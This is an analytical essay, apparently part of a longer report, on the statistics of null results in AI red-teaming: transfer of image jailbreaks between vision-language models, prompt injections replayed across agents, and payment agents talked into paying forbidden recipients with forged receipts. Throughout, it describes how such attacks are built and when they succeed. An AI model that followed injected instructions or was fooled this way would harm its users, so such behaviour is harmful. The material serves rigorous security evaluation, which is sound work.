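The mailbox team developed its wordings on Model A, so its 0 of 50 on Model B is a failed transfer. Even if the wordings work on A nearly every time, they may exploit a peculiarity of A that B doesn't share. B could then be just as vulnerable to wordings developed on B.

### Image jailbreaks on more than 40 models

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough null result of this kind. A vision-language model takes a picture and some text and replies in text. In the models studied, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a connector converts these into a form that a language model can use. An image jailbreak is a picture that makes such a model comply with harmful requests.

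Earlier results gave good reasons to expect these images to transfer. Doctored pictures often transfer between image classifiers, and in 2023 other researchers developed text jailbreaks on open models that also worked on closed ones such as GPT-4. If these images also transferred, an attacker could develop one on a free model and use it against commercial products.

Schaeffer and colleagues attacked and evaluated more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. With full access to a source model's internals, they adjusted a single image until the model became likely to give harmful answers to a whole set of requests. They then tested the image with new requests. Claude 3 Opus rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions). The researchers rescaled these ratings to run from 0% to 100%, so a score of 40% is an average rating, not the share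 of answers that were harmful.

Attacks on 30 models, one at a time, produced images that each worked on the source model but had at most a slight effect on any other. This was true whether or not the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, whether or not the language model had received safety training, and whether the image started as random noise or a photograph.

An image that works on several models should depend less on any one model's peculiarities. The researchers therefore formed three groups of eight models and optimised one image for each group. Each image needed about as much optimisation as an image for a single model. It jailbroke all eight models in its group but failed on every model outside the group.

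Transfer appeared only between models that were nearly identical. Four models started from the same components and differed only in their training data. An image developed on the first raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source model. In another test, which targeted the source model after further training, the effect faded as training went on. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. There was no transfer to a further variant, whose developers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model.

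Transfer improved when the researchers developed the image on more models closely related to the target. With eight such models, the image scored close to the maximum on the target, except when the target was the variant with the separately trained connector. The researchers acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar" models.

### Why this null result is informative

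Success on every source model served as a positive control. The partial transfer between near-identical models showed that the experiment could detect transfer where it existed, which success on the source models could not show. If the researchers had found no transfer anywhere, a reader might have suspected a fault in how they moved images from one model to another.

As a baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues compared each optimised image with the unoptimised image they had started from. An earlier paper by Niu and colleagues had reported successful transfer without such a baseline, and it counted any answer that did not open with a stock refusal as a success, even if the answer was nonsense. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target model the request from that paper's showcase example with no image at all, it produced almost the same harmful answer.

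They also measured the probability each model assigned to a set of prepared harmful answers, a measure that needs no judge. This was useful because they had discarded two other automated scorers whose results often differed from their own reading of the responses.

The study could have missed a transfer effect of a few percentage points, because the models' answers are partly random and scores fluctuated by about 10 points even without an attack. The exact binomial bound does not apply because the scores are average ratings, not counts of successes. Most of the models also came from one family with similar designs, which limits how far the result extends to other models, however many were tested.

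All the attacks used essentially one optimisation method, and the researchers acknowledge that a different one might have changed their findings. They "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs [vision-language models] do not exist", only that they largely failed to find any despite serious efforts.

### Raw inputs and internal representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (October 2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues propose an explanation for the failure. They distinguish attacks on a model's raw input from attacks on its internal representation, the numbers into which it converts that input. They hypothesize that attacks on raw inputs can transfer, while attacks on representations do not unless the two models represent things in closely matching ways.

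They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a network computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ turns the input x into a list of H numbers and w gives each number a weight in the output. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any alteration to x therefore has exactly the same effect on both.

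Now suppose the attacker adds a disturbance δ directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which is usually different. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging disturbance of its size for the first network, the damage to the second is a fraction cos θ of the damage to the first, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. This fraction is negative half the time, which means that the attack pushes the second network in the wrong direction. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about

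√(2/(πH))

For a representation of 4,096 numbers, this is 1.2%, so the second network is almost unaffected even though it computes the same function.

Gupta and colleagues then tested the hypothesis on real models. They trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting points. Pixel changes designed to fool one classifier fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often, whereas changes to the internal layers transferred much less. For language models, they replaced text jailbreaks with optimised lists of numbers fed directly into the model. These mostly failed on other models, but their strength varied widely between runs even on the source model, and the researchers accept that this limits what they can conclude.

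They also tested text jailbreaks on the family of vision-language models on which image jailbreaks had failed. Text jailbreaks developed on two of these models at a time did transfer to others, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the target. As predicted, even the attacks made of numbers transferred consistently among 13 fine-tuned versions of one small Llama model, whose representations were very similar.

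Gupta and colleagues argue that for a language model with an added vision encoder, only text is raw input, and a picture acts more like a disturbance inside the model. On this view, the hypothesis does not predict that image jailbreaks should transfer, even though a picture would normally count as raw input. In support, they found that no two of the models they compared represented the same pictures similarly just after the connector. When they optimised an attack at that point instead of in the picture, it transferred. Their argument agrees with the 2024 finding that training the connector differently was enough to prevent transfer.

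The experiments are good evidence that transfer depends on what two models have in common, but weaker evidence for a sharp division between inputs and representations, since the researchers already knew that image jailbreaks had failed when they classed pictures as representation attacks. The transfer of text jailbreaks also depends partly on similar representations. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 380 pairings of 20 open models and found that a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target better when the two models had similar representations. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, but no very similar pair showed poor transfer.

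### Images that do transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues had also suggested a simpler reason for their null result. An image of the size they used can take nearly 10^2,000,000 forms, compared with roughly 10^100 for a short text attack, so an optimiser can easily find an image that works only on the source model. They suggested that restricting the image might help attacks transfer.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, did restrict it, among other changes, and obtained substantial transfer from a single source model. A language model judged whether each answer satisfied the harmful request, so the success criterion was similar to the one used in 2024. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate on five unseen open models averaged 52%, compared with 6% without an attack. On three closed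 models, tested with milder requests, the average rose from 20% to 32%.

The image accounted for only part of the increase, because the attack also changes the wording of the request. When Cui and colleagues removed the image and kept the text, about 25% of AdvBench requests still succeeded on four of the open models, compared with 58% with the image. An image developed without the restrictions raised the rate to only 30%, which supports the guess about too much freedom. One of the four models, LLaVA, complied with 91% of the requests when given only the text. A fair baseline for an image should therefore remove the image and keep the rest of the attack.

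The evidence for closed models is weaker. The reported percentages suggest about 50 requests per model. If so, successes on Claude 3 Haiku rose from 3 (6%) to 8 (16%), and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.2 for that difference.

Cui and colleagues also ran two older attacks on the AdvBench requests. The first succeeded 70% of the time on the source model but only 5% of the time on the other models, which was no higher than the rate without an attack. This repeats the pattern of 2024. The second succeeded only 0.4% of the time on the source model, so its failure on the other models is not evidence about transfer.

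*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) reports much higher rates. They altered pictures so that closed models would describe a different scene, such as craft tools instead of a dog. They did not query the target models while developing the pictures, and their success rates were 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each rate comes from 100 pairs of pictures, and the 95% Wilson interval for Claude is 54% to 73%.

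| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Success criterion** | More harmful and useful answers than with the unoptimised image | An answer that satisfies a harmful request | A description that resembles a chosen target picture |
| **Purpose of one image** | Any harmful request | Any harmful request | One target scene |
| **Result on unseen models** | Little or no transfer, except to near-identical models | 52% on open models, 32% on closed models | 64% to 93% on closed models |

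The 2024 and October 2026 results do not conflict. A model that mistakes a dog for a set of tools has not complied with a harmful request. The mistake can still be dangerous, for instance in an agent that shops by looking at product photos. But a null result for jailbreaks can hold even if the model often misdescribes images, so it does not show that the model perceives them reliably.

The criterion for a matching description is also fairly loose. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted an attack as successful if a scoring model rated the similarity at 0.3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. For a variant of the attack that queries the target model, raising the threshold to 0.8 cut the success rate from 97% to 28% on GPT-5 and from 70% to 7% on Claude. The 0.3 threshold is defensible, since human annotators agreed with the resulting classifications in 94% of 300 cases, but it tests whether the model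 got the general scene wrong, not whether it reproduced the target in detail.

Cui and colleagues' result superseded the 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues because it used a similar criterion. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) goes further and reports image jailbreaks, developed on open models, that get past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Schaeffer and colleagues' observations still hold for the attacks they tried, and they were right to be cautious about other attacks.

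### Strong and weak source models

Whether an attack transfers can depend on the source model. Cui and colleagues found that transfer generally improved when the source model was larger or the target smaller. LLaVA was a poor source, which they attribute to the weak safety training of its language model.

The clearest evidence comes from a public prompt injection contest. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded on one of the contest's 13 models and replayed them on all 13 and two others. Models that cannot process images received only 2,449 of the attacks. The overall success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. Results also varied greatly with the model on which an attack had first succeeded.

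| Source model | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 44% to 81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% on Claude Opus 4.5, more than 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that broke the most robust model also worked on many others, but attacks that broke weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that getting past strong safety training requires exploiting a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, whereas simpler tricks are enough against a weak model.

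A failed transfer from a weak source is therefore poor evidence of robustness. Claude Opus 4.5 is vulnerable, since contest participants broke it, yet none of the attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on it. Such attacks almost always fail on a vulnerable target of this kind, so Kaur's likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a failure barely changes the odds that the target is vulnerable. Failed attacks from Claude Opus 4.5 are far more informative, because its attacks succeeded at least 44% of the time on every other model, all of them vulnerable. If an acceptable model never follows the injection, one failure multiplies the odds by at most 0.56, and five independent failures multiply them by at most 0.055.

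Dziemian and colleagues have published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. Replaying them on one of those closed models would probably produce close to 0 successes in 95 attempts. For 0 of 95, the usual formula gives an upper bound of 3.1% on the success rate, but that bound would apply only to attacks selected because they failed on closed models.

The mailbox team's 45 successes in 50 runs on A do not show that the test was hard enough for B. If A is a weak model and B a strong one, the same wordings would probably fail on B even if B had a serious weakness of its own. The team could replay attacks that have broken a model at least as robust as B, or develop new ones on B itself.

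The pattern in the table has other possible causes. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so attacks were not always developed on the model where they succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues note that this may inflate transfer. Also, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios in the main part of the contest. If those were the easiest scenarios, attacks from them would do well on other models for that reason alone. Comparing attacks within each scenario would control for this difference in difficulty.

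An attack can also fail on a second model by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the models they had originally broken, many failed, although those on the Claude and GPT models succeeded at least half the time. An attack collected after one lucky success will often fail on its next run, whether on the same model or a new one. Researchers should therefore compare the success rate on new models with the rate in reruns on the original model, not with 100%.

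### A payment agent on fourteen models

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, September 2026), a benchmark of payment agents, found much less transfer. Uchibeke replayed attacks from a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI bank agent into sending money. There were 2,809 attacks at the three levels where the agent could pay some recipients but not others. An attack succeeded against a model if money went to a forbidden recipient. Uchibeke ran each attack on 14 models, once with only the attacker's final message and once with the whole sequence of messages.

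With the final message alone, ten attacks succeeded, each against exactly one model. With the whole sequence, 73 attacks beat at least one model, 40 beat more than one, and none beat more than five. Uchibeke concludes that a company could probably escape a known attack by switching to another model but would "gain no general protection". Uchibeke founded the company that develops the payment check tested in the same paper, and this conclusion supports the case for such a check. But the data and the analysis script are public.

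Most of the 2,809 attacks in Uchibeke's data never beat any model, so their small share of successes is not a transfer rate. Dziemian and colleagues replayed only attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model. For a comparable figure, we can use Uchibeke's 73 successful sequences, which, after beating one model, beat each of the other 13 about 6% of the time.

Even that figure partly reflects luck. Most of the successes came from one technique, a forged receipt for a security check that never took place. The 103 attacks that used it succeeded 111 times on seven of the models and never on the other seven. That is a success rate of about 15% on the seven vulnerable models. If each attack had the same 15% chance on each of those seven, about 71 of the 103 would succeed on at least one model, about 30 would succeed on more than one, and the chance that any would succeed on more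 than five would be less than 1%. These numbers are close to what Uchibeke observed for all attacks together. The technique may therefore have transferred to half the models, even though individual attacks that used it appeared not to.

The seven models that never accepted a forged receipt each faced about 100 such attacks. If the attacks were independent, the upper bound on their success rate would be about 3%. But all the attacks came from eight sessions with the contest's agent. If the attacks within a session were so similar that each session counts as only one attempt, the bound is 31%.

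The success criterion matters here as much as it does for images. At one level of the test, 809 of 1,293 prompts led all 14 models to request a payment, and counting these requests as successes would have given almost the opposite result about transfer. Uchibeke does not count them as successful attacks because the payments went to a recipient the agent was allowed to pay, but does not claim that every payment was legitimate.

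## Variation studies: generalising across wordings, runs, models and environments

The mailbox team's upper bound, like the one for Uchibeke's forged receipts, depends on what counts as an independent attempt. The team should count either 50 runs or 5 wordings, depending on what it wants to generalise to.

### One test, several samples

The 0 of 50 result comes from 5 wordings, 10 runs of each, 1 user task, 1 model and 1 mailbox. Each of these numbers is a sample size. Other wordings might have succeeded, and the same wordings might have succeeded on another day, with another task, against another model or in a mailbox with different tools. The 5.8% bound allows only for chance variation between runs and treats everything else as fixed.

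Suppose that success rates vary between environments with variance V_env, between wordings with variance V_word, and between runs of the same wording with variance V_run. A team tests w wordings in e environments and runs each combination r times. Leaving aside interactions, such as a wording that works in only one environment, the variance of the average success rate is

V_env/e + V_word/w + V_run/(e × w × r)

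Extra runs reduce only the last term. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) likewise concludes that, in benchmarks that use language models as scorers, adding questions does not reduce the error from the choice of scorer. The study used three runs per combination because a design with only one cannot measure its own noise.

*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) reviewed three years of papers that report jailbreak success rates and found that only about 5% tested statistically whether the rate depended on the prompts.

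Some reports leave the trial unit unclear. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore estimate what share of such prompts would draw at least one such response in five tries (0.33% to 3.09%, with 95% confidence), but not what share of responses are harmful, which matters more to users. Changing how many attempts each attack makes and how it organises them can also reverse the ranking of two attacks, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) showed.

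### What ten runs of one wording are worth

Runs of the same wording tend to have the same outcome, and the intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strong this tendency is. It is the correlation between two runs of one wording, or equivalently the share of the total variance that lies between wordings. It is 0 if the wording makes no difference and 1 if runs of the same wording always agree.

The loss of information follows from the variance of a sum. Let each run count as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so that its variance is p(1 − p), and let the test have n runs, with m runs of each wording. The variance of the total is the sum of the n individual variances and the covariances between runs. Each run shares its wording with m − 1 others, which adds n(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed success rate:

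[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With independent runs, only the first bracket would remain. The second is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. If some wordings have more runs than others, the average number is a reasonable substitute for m. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would carry as much information:

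n_eff = n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For the team's 5 wordings with 10 runs each, the results are as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Upper bound from effective sample size | Upper bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 26 | 11% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 28% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 42% | 38% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% | 45% |

More runs cannot make up for a high correlation, because each wording adds at most 1/ρ to the effective sample size, however often the team repeats it. At ρ = 0.5, five wordings give an effective sample size of at most ten, and the team already has nine.

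Language models often give highly correlated answers when they repeat a task. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same answers ten times and found correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 on one benchmark, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. That study did not test resistance to attacks, but *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) came closer by sending 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of requests received the same label, such as "refuse" or "comply", all 20 times. Repeating a request adds very little at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word. Only 5% to 12% of requests changed label between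 seeds at that setting, and scorer errors caused some of those changes.

### Why the design effect is only approximate

The design effect corrects the variance of an average, but the upper bound depends on the probability that every attempt fails. The exact binomial formula also requires a whole number of independent attempts, and an effective sample size is usually not a whole number. Kaur therefore treats a bound calculated from an effective sample size as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

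A beta-binomial model does this by giving each wording its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The average rate is p = a/(a + b), and the correlation is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The chance that one wording fails m times in a row is

[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)]

Raising this to the power of the number of wordings gives the chance of a null result. The last column of the table shows the average success rate at which that chance is 5%. At ρ = 0.5 the bound is 19%, well below the 28% from the effective sample size, because ten failures in a row on a wording are strong evidence that its success rate is not middling. But the 19% depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and five wordings are far too few to check it. The 45% bound holds for any shape, as long as the five wordings are independent draws from the population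 of interest.

A null result also contains no information about ρ, because when all 50 outcomes are the same, there is no variance to divide between wordings and runs. Clustered standard errors, a common correction for grouped data, fail here because they are calculated from each outcome's distance from the average, and every distance is zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that these errors also gave unreliable intervals in small simulated datasets.

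The team must therefore estimate ρ from other data, such as its positive control on Model A. Suppose the attack succeeded on A in 45 of 50 runs. The estimated correlation is about 0.44 if four wordings worked 10 times out of 10 and the fifth worked 5 times, but zero if each wording worked 9 times. Five wordings give only a crude estimate, however, and B may respond to them differently. Without better evidence, the cautious choice is ρ = 1, which gives a bound of 45%.

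It would be better to avoid the problem at the design stage by running fifty wordings once each instead of five wordings ten times each. Both designs take fifty runs, but if the fifty wordings are independent draws, the 5.8% bound covers the population they came from. The team would have to write more attacks and would learn less about how consistently B responds to each one. A language model could write the variants, but they would then represent that model's rewordings, which may be less varied than a human attacker's.

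### A fixed set of attacks or a wider population

The team can defend both 5.8% and 45% because they are bounds on different averages. The 5.8% bound applies to the average success rate of these five wordings on B, even if their individual rates differ. The 45% bound applies to the average success rate across a population of wordings from which these five are a random sample.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST in February 2026 as AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy for ordinary benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the two kinds of accuracy had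 similar estimates but different intervals. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also accounts for the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models. Applied to the mailbox, a simple version would be

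ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] = μ + uᵢ

where pᵢ is the success rate of wording i, μ sets the typical level, and uᵢ is that wording's departure from it. The model assumes that the departures follow a normal distribution and estimates its spread. Averaging over that distribution gives a success rate for the population of wordings, including those that nobody tried. In the NIST evaluation, mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages, at the cost of more assumptions, some of which testers can check against the data.

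Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested AI systems scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether arguments are logically valid. They were more consistent across runs of the same question on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more between table questions. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore add questions to the table task before adding runs.

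Keller and colleagues studied accuracy, where models get some questions right and some wrong. A mixed model fitted only to 50 failures is nearly useless, because the best-fitting μ is minus infinity and the spread could take any value. It becomes useful when the team fits A's successes and B's failures together, or adds prior information about how much wordings usually differ.

### How much rewording changed the result

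Rahman and Kim's results for GPT-4o show how much success rates can vary with wording. Their ten standard attacks succeeded in 0 of 200 trials (reported interval 0% to 1.9%), and their reworded attacks succeeded in 64 of 160, or 40%. Correcting for clustering by counting each standard attack as one attempt would raise the interval's upper bound to 26%, still well below 40%. No correction for clustering could account for the difference, because the reworded attacks came from a different population.

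They then wrote five paraphrases of each of their two strongest attacks and ran every paraphrase ten times. For one attack, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across paraphrases, with an average of 52%. The published figures are consistent with two paraphrases always working, one working six times out of ten and two never working. If so, the estimated correlation between runs of the same paraphrase is 0.82, and the 50 runs gave about as much information as six independent attempts. A tester who picked one paraphrase at random would have had a 40% chance of getting one that never worked, and running it more times would probably not have helped. Trying three different paraphrases once each would have produced at least one success 96% of the time.

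The other attack did even worse after rewording. The original succeeded in all 20 trials, but its paraphrases succeeded only 14% of the time on average. Five paraphrases would average 14% if one worked seven times out of ten and the other four never worked.

Repeating the whole experiment also changed the result. Two batches with an identical set-up produced 51 and 64 successes in 160 trials each. Rahman and Kim call this a swing of about 13 points, but the rates (32% and 40%) differ by 8 percentage points, and 13 is the difference in the number of successes. If every trial had the same chance of success, luck would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. But most of these wordings either nearly always or nearly never worked, so luck would change the total much less. With the rates recorded for each wording in the higher batch, it would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time.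 Something other than luck in single trials therefore probably changed between the batches, though the evidence is only suggestive because those rates are also estimates.

Rahman and Kim acknowledge that their intervals do not account for the choice of wording or the variation between batches, and they present their pooled rates as describing only the wordings they chose.

Their largest null result on new ideas has the same limitation. They invented 13 new attacks, some of which they had predicted would work, and ran each ten times. None of the 130 trials succeeded. Their upper bound of 2.9% assumes that all the trials are independent. Counting each attack as one attempt raises the bound to 21%. The failures also depended on how they had written the rest of the page. When they put four similar ideas into a page that had already worked, 10 of 40 trials succeeded. The result shows that two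 researchers found it hard to invent an effective attack by hand, and they note that they did not test automated search.

Variation can also come from an attack's technical settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested one family of jailbreaks on the open model Mistral-7B in 36 settings, using the same 100 harmful requests each time. The best setting succeeded on 81% of requests, and 15 settings succeeded on none. A tester who used only one of those 15 would have reported 0 successes in 100 attempts, with an upper bound of 3% on the success rate.

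Maple and colleagues want researchers to list the settings they tried and publish the success rate for each, along with the mean and the best. They also propose reporting union coverage, the share of requests that succeeded in at least one setting. Union coverage was 100% for Mistral-7B and 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, although the best single setting for Llama reached only 17%. Part of the increase from 17% to 43% may come from trying each request 36 times instead of once. For a null result, the list of settings is the most useful item to report, because the success rates and union coverage are all zero.

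### The same attacks on a deployed product

The ChatGPT product leaked nothing in Rahman and Kim's 48 valid trials, although GPT-4o had leaked through the developer interface. They put the reworded attacks on public web pages, then used their own account to give the assistant a dummy secret and ask it to summarise each page. They ran two attacks 20 times each and two others eight times in total. Their 95% interval for the leak rate is 0% to 7.4%. If repeated runs of an attack always give the same result, the trials amount to only four observations, which give an upper bound of 53%.

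The comparison does not show why the product and the developer interface performed so differently. Rahman and Kim list five possible differences. The product may use another underlying model, clean web pages before the model reads them, run a separate program that detects injections, or give the model stricter instructions. The test also looked for leaks only in the assistant's reply, whereas the earlier agent could send data to an outside address, and replies may be the easiest route to filter. Any one of these differences might account for the zero result, and all of them could have been present at once.

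In response to one attack, the assistant noted that the page contained only a placeholder and explicitly refused to reveal the secret. Rahman and Kim take this as a sign that a classifier had examined the page, but a model with stricter instructions could have written the same reply. They also write that whatever stopped the leaks lies "above the base model", which is too strong a claim if the product may use a different model. Only OpenAI could change one component at a time to find the cause. The cause may matter little to users of the product, but a developer who builds on the interface cannot assume the same protection.

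### Certification over a declared distribution

So far the population of attacks has been vague. Statistical certification makes it explicit by defining a distribution of attacks and drawing the test from it at random. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, who built a programming language for writing such definitions, describe the procedure in three steps:

1. Draw independent prompts from the declared distribution.
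2. Run the system on each prompt and count how often it behaves as desired.
3. Calculate an interval for the true rate, usually with the exact Clopper–Pearson method.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, apply this to harmful conversations. They connect prompts with related meanings in a graph, so that a path through the graph is a plausible conversation. A shorter account for general readers, also titled *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, describes three levels of attacker. The weakest picks prompts independently, the next follows connected paths, and the strongest chooses each step based on the conversation so far. The trial unit is the whole conversation, because conversations are drawn independently while the prompts within each one depend on one another. For one distribution of conversations, about cybercrime, the lower bound on DeepSeek-R1's rate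 of catastrophic responses was over 70%.

If the mailbox team drew 50 attacks this way and all failed, the 5.8% bound would need no correction for clustering. It would apply to the average success rate across all attacks the program could generate, weighted by how often the program generates each one.

These weights are also the method's main weakness, because the bound limits only an average, while a real attacker looks for the attack that works best. The result also depends on the scorer and on how the testers define the distribution, and that distribution may leave out what attackers actually do.

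*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the share of attacks that a guard program misses. When the guard misses none, the formula reduces to the exact bound for zero successes. The paper explicitly states that the bound is valid only if its main assumption holds, namely that the attacks used for certification are independent draws from the stated distribution. The method also keeps these attacks separate from those used to design the guard, because reusing them would make the guard look better than it is.

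Certification can also remove run-to-run variation from a result. *BEAVER* (2025) uses a model's output probabilities, rather than repeated runs, to calculate guaranteed limits on how often its answers to a given prompt break a rule. Sampling error comes only from the choice of prompts, and the study accounts for it with Clopper–Pearson intervals.

### From one model to many

Suppose the team wanted to claim that current models in general resist this attack. The trial unit would then be a model, and B would be a sample of one. Even if B were known to be completely immune, the upper bound on the share of vulnerable models would be 1 − 0.05, or 95%. With no vulnerable models among six, the bound would be 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. To lower it to 5%, the team would have to test 59 models, each thoroughly enough to rule out a weakness, and find none vulnerable.

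Those numbers are valid only for a random sample of models, which nobody has. Researchers choose models that are popular, cheap or easy to run. No complete list of models exists to sample from, and any such list would soon be out of date.

Models also resemble one another, because their developers use similar data and training methods. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the errors of nine models from seven families on a language-understanding task. The errors overlapped so much that the nine models provided only about as much information as two independent ones, which implies an average correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, six models would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and the bound of 39% would rise to very roughly 80%. Vulnerability to an attack may be more or less correlated across models than errors on that task.

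A result on one model does not reliably predict the result on a similar model, either. One of Rahman and Kim's reworded attacks succeeded in every trial on GPT-4o and in none on GPT-4o mini, which is from the same developer. Another succeeded in 85% of trials on GPT-4o mini and in none on GPT-4o. Success rates varied just as widely between models when Dziemian and colleagues replayed contest attacks on 15 of them. A null result on a few models is therefore best reported as a result about those models, identified by name and version.

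### From one environment to another

The same bounds apply to environments, and they matter in practice. If an attack fails in the only mailbox tested, the upper bound on the share of mailboxes in which it would work is still 95%.

*GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that review and edit code, tested two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It tried ten paraphrases of each attack in a configuration file and ten in the description of a proposed code change, both of which the agent would read. All 20 attempts in the configuration file succeeded and all 20 in the description failed. Wording made no difference, unlike in Rahman and Kim's experiments. A tester who used only the description would have found 0 successes in 20 varied attempts, with an upper bound of 14% on the success rate and no sign of clustering by wording, and would have missed that both attacks worked every time in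 the configuration file. This test covered one workflow, with one run per paraphrase.

An environment also includes the scaffold, the software around a model that passes it instructions, divides up its work or gives it tools. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. The benchmarks measured bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so the study concerns ordinary safety behaviour rather than resistance to attacks.

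On average, two of the scaffolds changed the safety scores by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model, lowered them by 7.3 points, mainly because it often dropped the multiple-choice options. Its effect also varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A team that measured the scaffold's effect on one of these models would have predicted the wrong direction for the other.

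Gringras also estimated how reliably a single combined score would rank models across such conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval runs from nearly useless to very good, despite tens of thousands of evaluations, because the study covered only six models and four benchmarks. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration they intend to use.

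### The assumption that links a test to real use

As Kaur argues, a null result applies to real use only under an assumption that links test inputs to real ones. Let h(x) be the probability that input x causes harm, Q the distribution of test inputs and P the distribution of inputs in real use. If n draws from Q produce no harmful outcomes, we can put an upper bound on the average of h under Q. Without such an assumption, we can't bound its average under P, however large n is.

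One possible link is that no input is more than C times as common in real use (P) as in the test (Q). The average harm under P is then at most C times the average under Q. With C = 3, the team's 5.8% becomes 17.4%. Such a limit may be plausible for ordinary users, but it usually isn't for attackers, because they can write inputs that the test could never have produced, and then no finite C exists.

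Testers can also draw their inputs from real use, which makes P and Q nearly the same. Current benchmarks don't do this. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But most of those queries came from ordinary users, and attacks should look different, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attackers. Kaur considers a large public collection of real attacks more urgent than bigger benchmarks. For prompt injection, the 15,000 planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found online are a start, but attackers may write different ones for a system that stops these.

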